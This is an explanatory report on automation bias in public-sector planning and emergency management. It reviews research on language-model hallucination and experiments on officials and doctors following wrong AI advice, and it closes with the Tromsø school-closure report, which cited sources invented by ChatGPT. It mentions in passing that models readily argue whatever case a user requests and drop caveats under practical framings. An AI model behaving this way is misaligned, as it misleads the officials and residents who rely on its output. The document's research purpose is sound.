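# Automation bias and unverified AI outputs in public-sector planning and emergency management

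## What automation bias is and how AI text reaches official decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount, or never look for, evidence against it. Much of the early research was on pilots working with flight computers. Automation bias now matters in town halls and emergency control rooms because officials there have begun to write with language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce answers, reports or code on request. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot run on such models. A planner can ask for a draft housing strategy, or an emergency manager for an evacuation plan, and within minutes get a document that looks finished but may be partly false. The consequences depend largely on whether anyone checks the document against other evidence before the council votes or the warning goes out.

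### Two errors and two neighbouring ideas

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it. They make a commission error when they act on a wrong output without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

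A planning officer makes a commission error if they ask a model whether a building site lies in a flood zone, read that it does not, and recommend approval, although the council's own flood map puts the site inside the zone. A colleague makes an omission error if they ask for a list of constraints on the same site, the list leaves out a protected burial ground, and they never check the heritage register. Emergencies leave less time to notice either error. A duty manager makes a commission error if they send residents over a closed bridge because an AI-drafted plan names it, although the road log contains a closure notice. They make an omission error if they rely on an AI summary of the night's incident reports and so never learn of a gas leak that the summary left out.

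In Skitka's first experiment, students with an imperfect monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided group still did better over the full run of 100 events, so a tool can improve overall performance while making people worse at catching its failures. Skitka also asked why commission errors happen. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may see it and give it less weight than the machine's answer. An office needs to know which is happening, because a rule that makes officers open the flood map will help those who would not have looked, but not those who look and decide the map must be out of date.

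Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which is a failure to monitor an automated system. For example, an operator might stop checking the river gauges because the phones are ringing and the alarm has always worked. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency where people juggle several tasks and the automated one competes for their attention. Automation bias concerns what a person concludes or does with the output, and it can affect even an unhurried reviewer with only one document to check. The two overlap, and either can cause an omission error.

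Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or favouring evidence for a view one already holds, and it can occur without a machine. For example, an officer who wants a bypass might accept a model's traffic forecast because it supports the road. Automation bias is the better description if the officer would also have accepted a forecast against the road, rather than rejecting it and asking again, which would suggest confirmation bias. In practice the two often occur together, since a model will readily write the case for whatever its user has asked it to support.

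### Where the false statements come from

A language model learns from a large body of text which continuations are likely, and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact, such as a source or an event that does not exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explained statistically why hallucinations appear even when the training text contains no errors. Sorting true sentences from false ones is easier than writing true ones, and they proved that, after the first stage of training, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so no model can sort true statements about them from false ones well. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at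 least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Like birthdays, many facts in municipal documents may appear only once in a model's training text, or never. Examples include the year a particular culvert last flooded and the number of beds in one rest centre.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of model quality give no credit for that answer, so developers end up rewarding guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The older model would rank higher if only correct answers counted, because it got 24% right and the newer one got 22%. But the older model got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while the newer one got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

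Invented sources fit the same account. References have a regular format (authors, title, journal, year), but the facts in them follow no rule, so a model can reproduce the format perfectly and still get the facts wrong. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to supply a missing reference for passages from medical papers. Across all the models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail. The test was a hard case because the models had no web search, the prompt demanded a complete reference, and most of the passages had carried a fabricated reference when first published. An official who uses a chatbot with search switched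 on will probably get fewer invented references.

The usual remedy is retrieval, which means having the model answer from supplied documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an early test of legal research tools, describes two steps. The system first finds documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model then writes an answer from them. Either step can go wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists the common failures: the passages are on the right topic but do not contain the answer, the documents conflict, or the model overlooks material in the middle of a long input. A council archive with three versions of the same flood strategy can produce all of these failures at once.

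Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but point out that a model trained to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) supports this with tests that asked models about things missing from the documents supplied. With the shortest documents, 28 of 35 models invented answers at least 10% of the time, and with the longest, every model tested did. The best model on the short documents invented answers to 1.19% of the questions, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

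AI systems with web search have a similar record. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by ten such systems had probably never existed. The average was 10.7% for systems that run many searches and write a long report, and 4.8% for those that search once. When the researchers gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works, dead links fell below 1%. This check is easy and worth doing, but a working link shows only that a page exists, so somebody still has to read the page to learn whether it supports the sentence.

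### Why a clean draft is harder to check

Reviewers have always looked for signs that a writer was hurrying or pasting, such as a misspelt street name, a half-finished reference or a paragraph in a different style, and experienced reviewers slow down when they find one. Text from language models lacks these signs, so a false sentence has the same grammar, layout and tone as the true ones around it. OpenAI explains that spelling and punctuation follow consistent patterns, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow, while errors about rare facts remain.

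AI-generated references can mix real and invented details. When the models tested by Topaz and colleagues cited a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the right list of authors only 51.7% of the time. The wrong lists usually paired a correct first author with invented co-authors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an earlier finding that fabricated references often combine real authors with fictitious titles. A reviewer who knows the field may recognise an author's name and accept the reference without checking it.

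Retrieval can make errors sparser and so harder to spot. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) found that, at worst, about one in five answers from a system built on GPT-5 contained unsupported content. More commonly, an otherwise sound answer contained an isolated bad claim. For one system built on the older GPT-4, 30.8% of answers on data protection law contained unsupported content, but only 2.9% of individual claims were unsupported. A reader who checked a few of those claims and found them supported would have learned very little about whether the next one was.

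The evidence about readers is less direct. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, argues from earlier research that fluent explanations make advice more credible, and that a model's uniform tone across subjects leaves non-specialists with few ways to judge its advice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that people may follow wrong automated advice because they miss signs of error. They cite an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when correcting them took extra effort. None of this work tested how planning committees respond to AI-drafted plans, so it is only a reasonable inference that polished text makes officials in particular less vigilant.

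### From prompt to decision

Suppose an officer in a coastal town asks an AI model to draft a new flood plan. The first failure can come from the wording of the request, before there is any text to check. If the officer asks for the case for a higher sea wall, the draft will argue for one. Even a neutral request for advice can lead the model to leave out warnings. Okumura gave four current models statistics that showed correlation but could not establish cause. The models kept the proper caveats in 91.7% to 100% of responses when the request had an academic framing, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice. The scenarios concerned businesses adopting AI, not sea walls, but an official's request looks far more like the practical version.

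When an officer edits a model's draft, the editing feels like checking. The officer shortens paragraphs, fixes the tone and puts in the right department's name, and so reads every sentence without comparing any of them with a record. Verification here means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the same system, so asking the model whether its figures are correct does not count. Asking the model to review its work can still help. A single follow-up request to reconsider the causal reasoning restored the caveats in 71.4% to 100% of Okumura's cases. But *SoK* points out that a model's critique of its own material relies on the same fallible judgement that produced it.

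The draft then goes to a manager, and perhaps also to a lawyer or the engineers. Each reads for their own concerns and can easily assume that the author looked up the facts. This assumption is reasonable if nobody has told them that a model wrote the text, because a person who cites a drainage survey has normally looked at it. Several people may therefore sign the document without anyone having checked the facts.

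Councillors are in an even weaker position. They may receive a summary and a recommendation a few days before the meeting, without the underlying sources. They can question the officer's judgement, but they have little chance of spotting a wrong rainfall figure in an appendix. Once they adopt the plan, next year's grant application will cite it as a source, and checking the application against the plan won't reveal the error.

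### What a check of twenty claims can find

Managers who know all this often settle for a spot check. Suppose the town's plan makes 200 factual claims and six of them are false, a rate of 3%, close to that of the GPT-4 legal system. A reviewer picks 20 claims at random and checks each one properly. The chance of finding at least one false claim is 100% minus the chance that all six fall among the 180 claims left unchecked. The first false claim is among those 180 with probability 180/200. Given that, 179 unchecked places remain among 199, and so on through the six:

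(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) × (175/195) ≈ 0.527

A reviewer who recognises every false claim in the sample will therefore find at least one about 47% of the time. For a reviewer who recognises four out of five, the figure is about 40%. Checking a larger sample is more likely to reveal that the document contains false claims, but it is still a poor way to remove them.

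| Claims checked, out of 200 | Chance of finding at least one false claim | Chance of finding all six | False claims left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47% | about 1 in 2 million | 5.4 |
| 50 | 83% | 0.02% | 4.5 |
| 78 | 95% | 0.3% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.4% | 3.0 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 20 claims is weak evidence that a plan is accurate, because a plan with 26 false claims would still pass such a check about one time in twenty. Finding an error is more informative, and the sensible response is to check all the remaining claims. Correcting only that error would leave most of the plan's errors in place.

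Random sampling also treats every claim as equally important, although decisions always depend on some claims more than others. If the case for the sea wall rests on one flood level, and that figure is wrong, a random check of 20 claims has a 10% chance of including it. A reviewer with time for 20 checks would do better to list the claims that the recommendation depends on and verify all of those first. The reviewer can then check a random sample of the remaining claims to estimate how error-prone the rest of the draft is.

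### Four questions

News reports of AI errors in government tend to treat several separate issues as one. For example, when an invented reference appears in a plan, the headline is that AI misled the council. Four questions distinguish these issues.

Establishing that an AI output was wrong requires an independent record and the exact statement, since a real report with a garbled title is a different fault from a report that never existed. The output counts as checked only if someone compared the statement with outside evidence before the decision. A signature or a policy requiring human review is not enough to show that this happened.

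Whether a false statement changed the decision is usually the hardest question to answer, because it depends on what officials would have done without the statement. Minutes, dated drafts and the other evidence officials had can help. If the vote came before the draft, the draft did not cause it. If the records don't show whether the statement changed the decision, nobody knows.

The resulting harm can be flooded houses, a cancelled event, a wasted fee or a consultation that residents no longer trust. Harm can also follow when the false information did not affect the decision. Suppose a town's plan cites a drainage study that does not exist and nobody looked for it, but the council voted for a new wall because its engineers had already found the old one cracked. The engineers' work supports the decision, but the council still has to withdraw the plan, correct it and explain to residents why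 it cited a study that nobody had read.

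## Experiments on whether officials follow wrong advice

Researchers have rarely given public officials wrong advice and recorded what they decided. They have tested students, doctors and members of the public far more often, and the share of people who follow wrong advice ranges from a few per cent to well over half. Among the groups tested, Dutch civil servants, Dutch police officers and American military cadets are the most similar to planners and emergency managers.

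### Dutch civil servants and teachers' contracts

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Nothing else differed between the two groups, so if participants followed the algorithm more often than the expert, it would have to be because the prediction came from a machine.

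Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find that people followed advice from an algorithm more often than advice from a human expert, either in their first experiment, with 605 participants, or in their second, with 904. They then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and again found no general automation bias.

The comparison shows only that people did not defer more to the algorithm than to the human adviser. They may still have deferred too much to both. A housing officer who accepts any confident forecast, whether from a consultant or a computer, and never checks the census tables would show no automation bias in this design. A wrong forecast from the computer would still end up in the housing plan.

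The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the ethnic background of the teacher predicted to perform poorly. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

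The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, relying in part on an algorithm with discriminatory results. This explanation is plausible, but the third experiment was run with different participants as well as at a later date, so civil servants might have resisted the stereotype even without the scandal. Selective adherence was therefore found in only one of the two experiments that tested for it.

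In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, Dutch police officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. This behaviour is closer to confirmation bias than to automation bias. It protects the public when the officer is right and the system is wrong, but not when both make the same mistake.

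### West Point cadets and the aircraft task

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group had attended university and was 25 or younger, to match the cadets.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice that was supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random. They could then keep or change their answer.

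In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it against a guide. Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias only when someone in these rounds changed their answer to match wrong AI advice. Cadets did so in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and members of the public in 9.0%.

Those percentages look reassuringly low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make the error. Kahn and colleagues therefore ran a logistic regression on the 870 rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The coefficient for being a cadet was −0.937. A logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Reversing the logarithm gives the odds ratio:

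e^(−0.937) ≈ 0.39

A cadet's odds of following the wrong advice were about 39% of those of a similar member of the public. The standard error of 0.371 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% for that figure, so the true gap could be fairly modest or very large. The model's predicted rates of following wrong advice are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Cadets changed their answers at almost the same rate for the algorithm (6.5%) and the human analyst (6.1%), which is consistent with the Dutch experiments. How thoroughly the adviser had been tested mattered more, with cadets changing 8.5% of their answers for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. For the public, the corresponding rates were 11.7% and 11.4%.

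Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. The analysis includes 1,592 public rounds, about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to count people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

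The cadets' results may be relevant to emergency managers because they suggest that people preparing for high-stakes work can resist a quick wrong answer when the means of checking it is in front of them. The results cannot show that military training is the reason, because the training was not assigned at random, the cadets volunteered, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, although the regression adjusts for this.

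Unlike the cadets, an emergency manager reviewing an AI-drafted shelter plan also has no guide to the correct answer, and the error may be one wrong bed count among hundreds of correct details. The experiment could not measure omission errors, so it does not show whether cadets would notice that a plan left out the care homes. But a manager with twenty years of flood experience may spot problems that a 22-year-old cadet would miss.

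### Deliberately wrong answers from language models

Language models give reasons for their advice, unlike the aircraft adviser, which gave a one-word label. The clearest tests of how professionals respond to wrong advice from these models come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

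The researchers gave half of the doctors recommendations with serious errors inserted in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with flawed advice averaged 73.3% and the others 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Half of the cases in the flawed group contained no planted error, so the drop in performance on the other half was probably larger than these average differences.

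But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group working without AI. A doctor who noticed an error and relied on their own knowledge would still lack the help that the other group received. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from the lack of correct advice rather than from harm done by wrong advice. Other research suggests that wrong advice also does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

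The errors in that Pakistani trial were planted, and may have been more or less convincing than a model's own mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI answer with its sources. The doctors judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then revise their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

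In 48 cases, a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors abandoned their correct answer in 2 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI's answer, and in 15 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the sources may not have caused all of the difference, because a doctor who had already accepted the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. The finding should still concern any office that treats a list of references as a safeguard.

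Neither trial used planners or emergency managers. Doctors have years of training in diagnosis, while a council officer may ask a model about drainage, procurement and crowd safety in one afternoon.

Officials also use the same tool repeatedly, so they might learn when to distrust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions on science, logic and probability. In their first experiment, students discussed five questions with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a chosen answer, and learned the correct answer after each discussion. Among students who saw the model get the first four questions wrong, 61% still switched to its answer on the fifth. The researchers had picked a fifth question that each student was unsure about, and would have expected about 40% to switch by chance.

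Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people learned to tell a consistently right model from a consistently wrong one only when they received feedback. With feedback, they followed the right model 67% of the time and the wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Planning offices usually don't get prompt feedback. An officer who relies on a wrong population forecast may have changed jobs by the time the next census shows it was wrong.

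### Trust under time pressure

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency, when they have little time to judge whether it deserves their trust. A robot first guided each of the 26 participants through a building, and it guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just watched it make mistakes. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

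The experiment, in which 26 people followed one robot, became a standard example of overtrust, but it cannot show how much of their behaviour was due to the machine. Participants knew they were in a university study and may have assumed that its staff would not lead them into danger. They might have followed an official-looking human guide just as readily.

Later work suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on when people receive the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments with seemingly conflicting results. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues had people decide first, and those with more time were more likely to accept the AI's advice. In both experiments, people in a hurry tended to stay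 with the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own. A duty officer under time pressure may therefore be more likely to follow an evacuation route that an AI system suggests at the start of a flood than one it suggests after the officer has chosen another.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians on simulated emergencies involving injured children. The clinicians heard a report lasting about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to decide on treatment. At the end of some reports, a simulated AI system recommended whether to give a blood transfusion or operate on the brain. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of these recommendations wrong. Even so, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as without AI support.

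The researchers also recorded when each clinician chose an answer, which most studies of this kind do not do. In 71 decisions, a clinician saw a wrong recommendation before moving on, and 34 of these decisions were wrong. In 26 of the 34, the clinician had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians switched to a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation in two cases, and gave a wrong first answer after seeing it in the other six. The wrong advice may still have discouraged clinicians from reconsidering some of those 26 answers.

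### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the rates are calculated. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists in a trial adopted a wrong AI output, and did worse as a result, in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so it misled them in about 10% of the cases where it could have. A council considering a tool needs both the overall rate, which indicates how often the tool will mislead staff if it stays as accurate as it was in the trial, and the rate among wrong outputs, which indicates how well staff will handle its errors.

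The form of the advice also matters. The Dutch participants saw the same prediction regardless of its stated source. Jones and colleagues let the advisers argue in conversation, and people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so the models may simply have argued better. In another of their experiments, conversations with a model were substantially more persuasive than a single line stating its answer. People may therefore give no special weight to a machine's score but still be persuaded by its arguments.

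People can also follow numerical advice partway. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts about a municipal task, received advice and then revised their forecasts. When two AI systems gave advice, participants gave their own first estimate roughly a third of the weight. If an officer expected to need 100 emergency beds and both systems forecast 160, that weighting would produce a final figure of 140. A wrong forecast would then only partly shift the plan, whereas an officer choosing between two evacuation routes can't partly follow the advice.

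Task difficulty probably explains more than either of these. The cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, but radiologists have no such guide when they read a mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers classified only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced specialists, doing their own job, were wrong on more than half of these mammograms.

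*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites broader evidence that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. Much of what officials ask language models for is hard to verify, since checking one paragraph on flood risk may mean finding three surveys and calling an engineer. The mammogram result may therefore predict behavior in a planning office better than the aircraft result does, even though cadets resemble officials more in other ways.

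It is harder to predict how real stakes would affect the results. Mistakes in these experiments could not harm anyone. Real danger might make people more careful, but it might also make them more afraid to overrule the machine. Some of the clinicians tested by Mastrianni and colleagues worried that ignoring a recommendation could have legal consequences, and one trainee surgeon expected to find it harder to go against the AI in real time. An experiment with imaginary patients cannot show which effect would be stronger.

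### Which remedies work

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. Mastrianni and colleagues report that this can make people less likely to accept AI recommendations, but this includes correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, and users find such systems less useful. They also review an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the advice first. Deciding first therefore suits planning applications better than flood warnings, which allow less time.

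Whether people see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own may matter less when the AI is generally good. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, in either order. Other ways of forcing people to think have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people writing with AI. Most differences in how often people missed the AI's errors were not statistically significant.

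Adding explanations to the system's advice has done little to help. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust, and *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. These results fit what Jones and colleagues found about argument. An explanation gives the reader something to check, but it also makes a wrong answer more convincing.

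Warnings work better when they are about the specific answer on the screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

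The gain is useful, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial tested the two warnings together, so it can't show which one helped. The ratings came from three other language models, which adds cost and can still miss errors, because models trained on similar text may all approve the same false claim.

General warnings are easier to give but seem weaker. Jones and colleagues told their students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, and many still followed it. Every student received this warning, so the experiment cannot show whether more would have followed the adviser without it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared warnings using logic questions and estimation problems. Measures such as disclaimers made people follow wrong advice less often, but generally did not make them better at judging when to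 follow the model.

The evidence on training has a similar gap. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and wrong advice still lowered their scores, so a course of that kind is not enough by itself. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. The West Point comparison includes a group without the training, but it can't separate the effect of the training from the effects of everything else about the cadets.

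Older research on accountability is more encouraging. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The experiment predates language models, and accountability is easier to enforce in a laboratory than in a council. It still suggests that managers should be specific about what staff must answer for, since an officer who is asked only whether a report is on time has little reason to check it.

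Feedback produced the largest change in behaviour in any of these experiments, but it has to come from outside the model. A planning office could provide it by checking a sample of last month's AI answers against its own records and telling the officers who used them which ones were wrong. This would take staff time, and it might only teach officers to trust the tool less. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback made students warier of the bad adviser, but on the last question the students as a whole were no more accurate after talking to the model (47%) than before (51%).

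## Tromsø: a school closure plan drafted with ChatGPT

In February 2025, the municipality of Tromsø in northern Norway proposed closing eight schools and published a report of about 120 pages to support the plan. Officials had used ChatGPT on parts of the report, and several of the studies it cited did not exist. The case is unusually well documented because the withdrawn report, an outside evaluation and the local newspapers' accounts of their investigations are all public.

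### From budget crisis to withdrawal

The council had wanted fewer and larger schools since October 2021, when it adopted principles for closures and mergers. The principles also required a systematic analysis before any change. By November 2024, the need to save money had made the matter urgent. Giske, Skog and colleagues, who covered the story for the local newspaper iTromsø, write in *Skolen min* that the municipality had to cut several hundred million kroner to avoid becoming the first large Norwegian city under state administration.

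On 18 February 2025, the municipal director, who heads the administration, put two documents out for public consultation. One set out the proposed structure of schools and nurseries. The other, Tromsø municipality's *Ny barnehage- og skolestruktur*, was the evidence base, with a chapter on research and a list of 18 sources. At public meetings in March, many parents and staff complained that the facts were weak and the analysis thin.

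Staff who train teachers at the University of Tromsø found the false sources when they looked up the references while preparing a response to the consultation. SKUP's *Kommunedirektøren og anbudssaken* (2026), an account from the rival newspaper Nordlys, credits three school researchers with the work behind the story. iTromsø then searched library and research databases and phoned researchers named in the report. According to digi.no's *The scandal in Tromsø* (2025), it could trace only seven of the 18 sources. The report listed a 2018 book by Thomas Nordahl, a professor of education, who never wrote it. Peder Haug, another professor, published a book called *Inkludering* in 2014, but the report gave it a longer title that Haug did not recognise.

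The story broke on 27 March. The municipal director, Stig Tore Johnsen, admitted the errors the same day and stopped the consultation for six months. The municipality withdrew the case, and the education director, Kari Henriksen, then left the post. digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* quotes Henriksen as saying that leaders must take responsibility for errors in their area.

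Johnsen stepped down at the end of September. Giske and colleagues count both departures as results of the affair, but their own list of articles links Johnsen's to new whistleblower reports and a procurement scandal. While looking into who had written the school report, iTromsø found that the municipality had hired one of the writers without following the tendering rules. It then found nearly 300 contracts, worth over 200 million kroner, that might also have broken the rules. So the invented sources contributed to Johnsen's departure only indirectly.

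### How the work was organised

The municipality hired the consultancy PwC to find out what had gone wrong. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) drew on interviews and documents that PwC did not independently verify. It examined the organisation rather than the conduct of individuals.

PwC found that officials had first asked ChatGPT to summarise an existing text about school size. When they then asked for sources, it added references to the text, some to publications that do not exist. PwC lists seven invented sources, fewer than the 11 that iTromsø could not trace. Some of the others may be real reports that were poorly cited. One entry, for example, gives only a title, a year and the name of the University of Stavanger.

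A working group of three did most of the writing. The project leader came from another department, and the adviser who knew the 2021 principles left in September 2024, during a hiring freeze. A former head teacher took over as a consultant. Members asked for more expertise in schools but did not get it. Several people told PwC that the project was also short of people who could write.

The project group encouraged the use of AI to make the writing easier, and most of this use was through private ChatGPT accounts. The municipality had decided it was not ready to give all staff the paid version of Microsoft Copilot, but it sometimes paid for individual accounts with services such as ChatGPT if a manager approved. Its AI policy, adopted in September 2024, required staff to always check AI text and never assume it was correct. A news item on the intranet linked to the policy, but nobody trained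 staff to follow it. PwC could not establish whether the policy was already in force when the group asked ChatGPT for sources.

Each author was responsible for checking their own text, and other members of the project group read as much as they chose. The education department had a written procedure that called for managers to review drafts, but some of the working group had never heard of it. The working group lost two days when managers brought the deadline forward. The education director and the municipal director received the documents on Friday 14 February, and the heads of schools and nurseries saw the proposal the following Monday. PwC doubts that this kind of reading by senior managers could have exposed a false reference.

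Time pressure only partly explains why the false sources were published. Somebody had left a comment in the working draft asking whether AI had generated the sources, and iTromsø later reported that a warning about them came two months before publication. The working group told PwC that it had started checking the reference list but did not finish. Checking all 18 references at ten minutes each would have taken three hours. Assuming that only the seven sources on PwC's list were false, a reviewer who looked up five of the 18 at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

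PwC argues more convincingly that nobody had to act on the comment because no single person was responsible for quality. The project's risk analysis listed 21 risks, including local opposition and a shortage of time, but did not mention AI.

### The chat logs and the right to see them

Newspapers asked for the ChatGPT conversations, but the municipality refused, changing its reasons several times. Velatir's *The Tromsø AI Scandal*, a company blog post, reports that the municipality first described the conversations as internal documents and later as mere "electronic traces". iTromsø, Nordlys and the broadcaster NRK appealed the refusal.

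iTromsø then learned that the municipality had given the logs to PwC. It argued that they must therefore be documents, and ones that the municipality had already shared with an outsider. The appeal went to the County Governor, who represents the state in the region, but the municipality forgot to include the complaint that made this argument. The newspaper pointed out the omission, and the County Governor demanded the logs. After several months, by Giske and colleagues' account, the County Governor decided that chat logs fall under Norway's freedom of information law. iTromsø received several hundred pages.

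Under that law, case documents are open unless an exemption applies, so the decision lets people request chat logs, though some pages may be withheld. This access matters because a log, unlike a finished report, can show whether an official asked for a balanced summary or a case for closure, and which parts of the answer went into the report unchanged.

The right to see a log is of little use if nobody keeps the log. PwC found that the municipality had no archiving guidelines and that the project group was barely aware of its duties. If officials use private accounts, one person may be able to delete the only record.

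According to Giske and colleagues, the logs contain an instruction from the project leader telling ChatGPT not to quality-check text and sources. The project leader may have deliberately chosen to skip checking, or may only have wanted to stop ChatGPT from rewriting a passage that needed shortening. It is unclear which, because their account paraphrases the instruction and leaves out the conversation around it. The more serious failure is that no person looked up the sources, since a check by ChatGPT would not have counted as verification.

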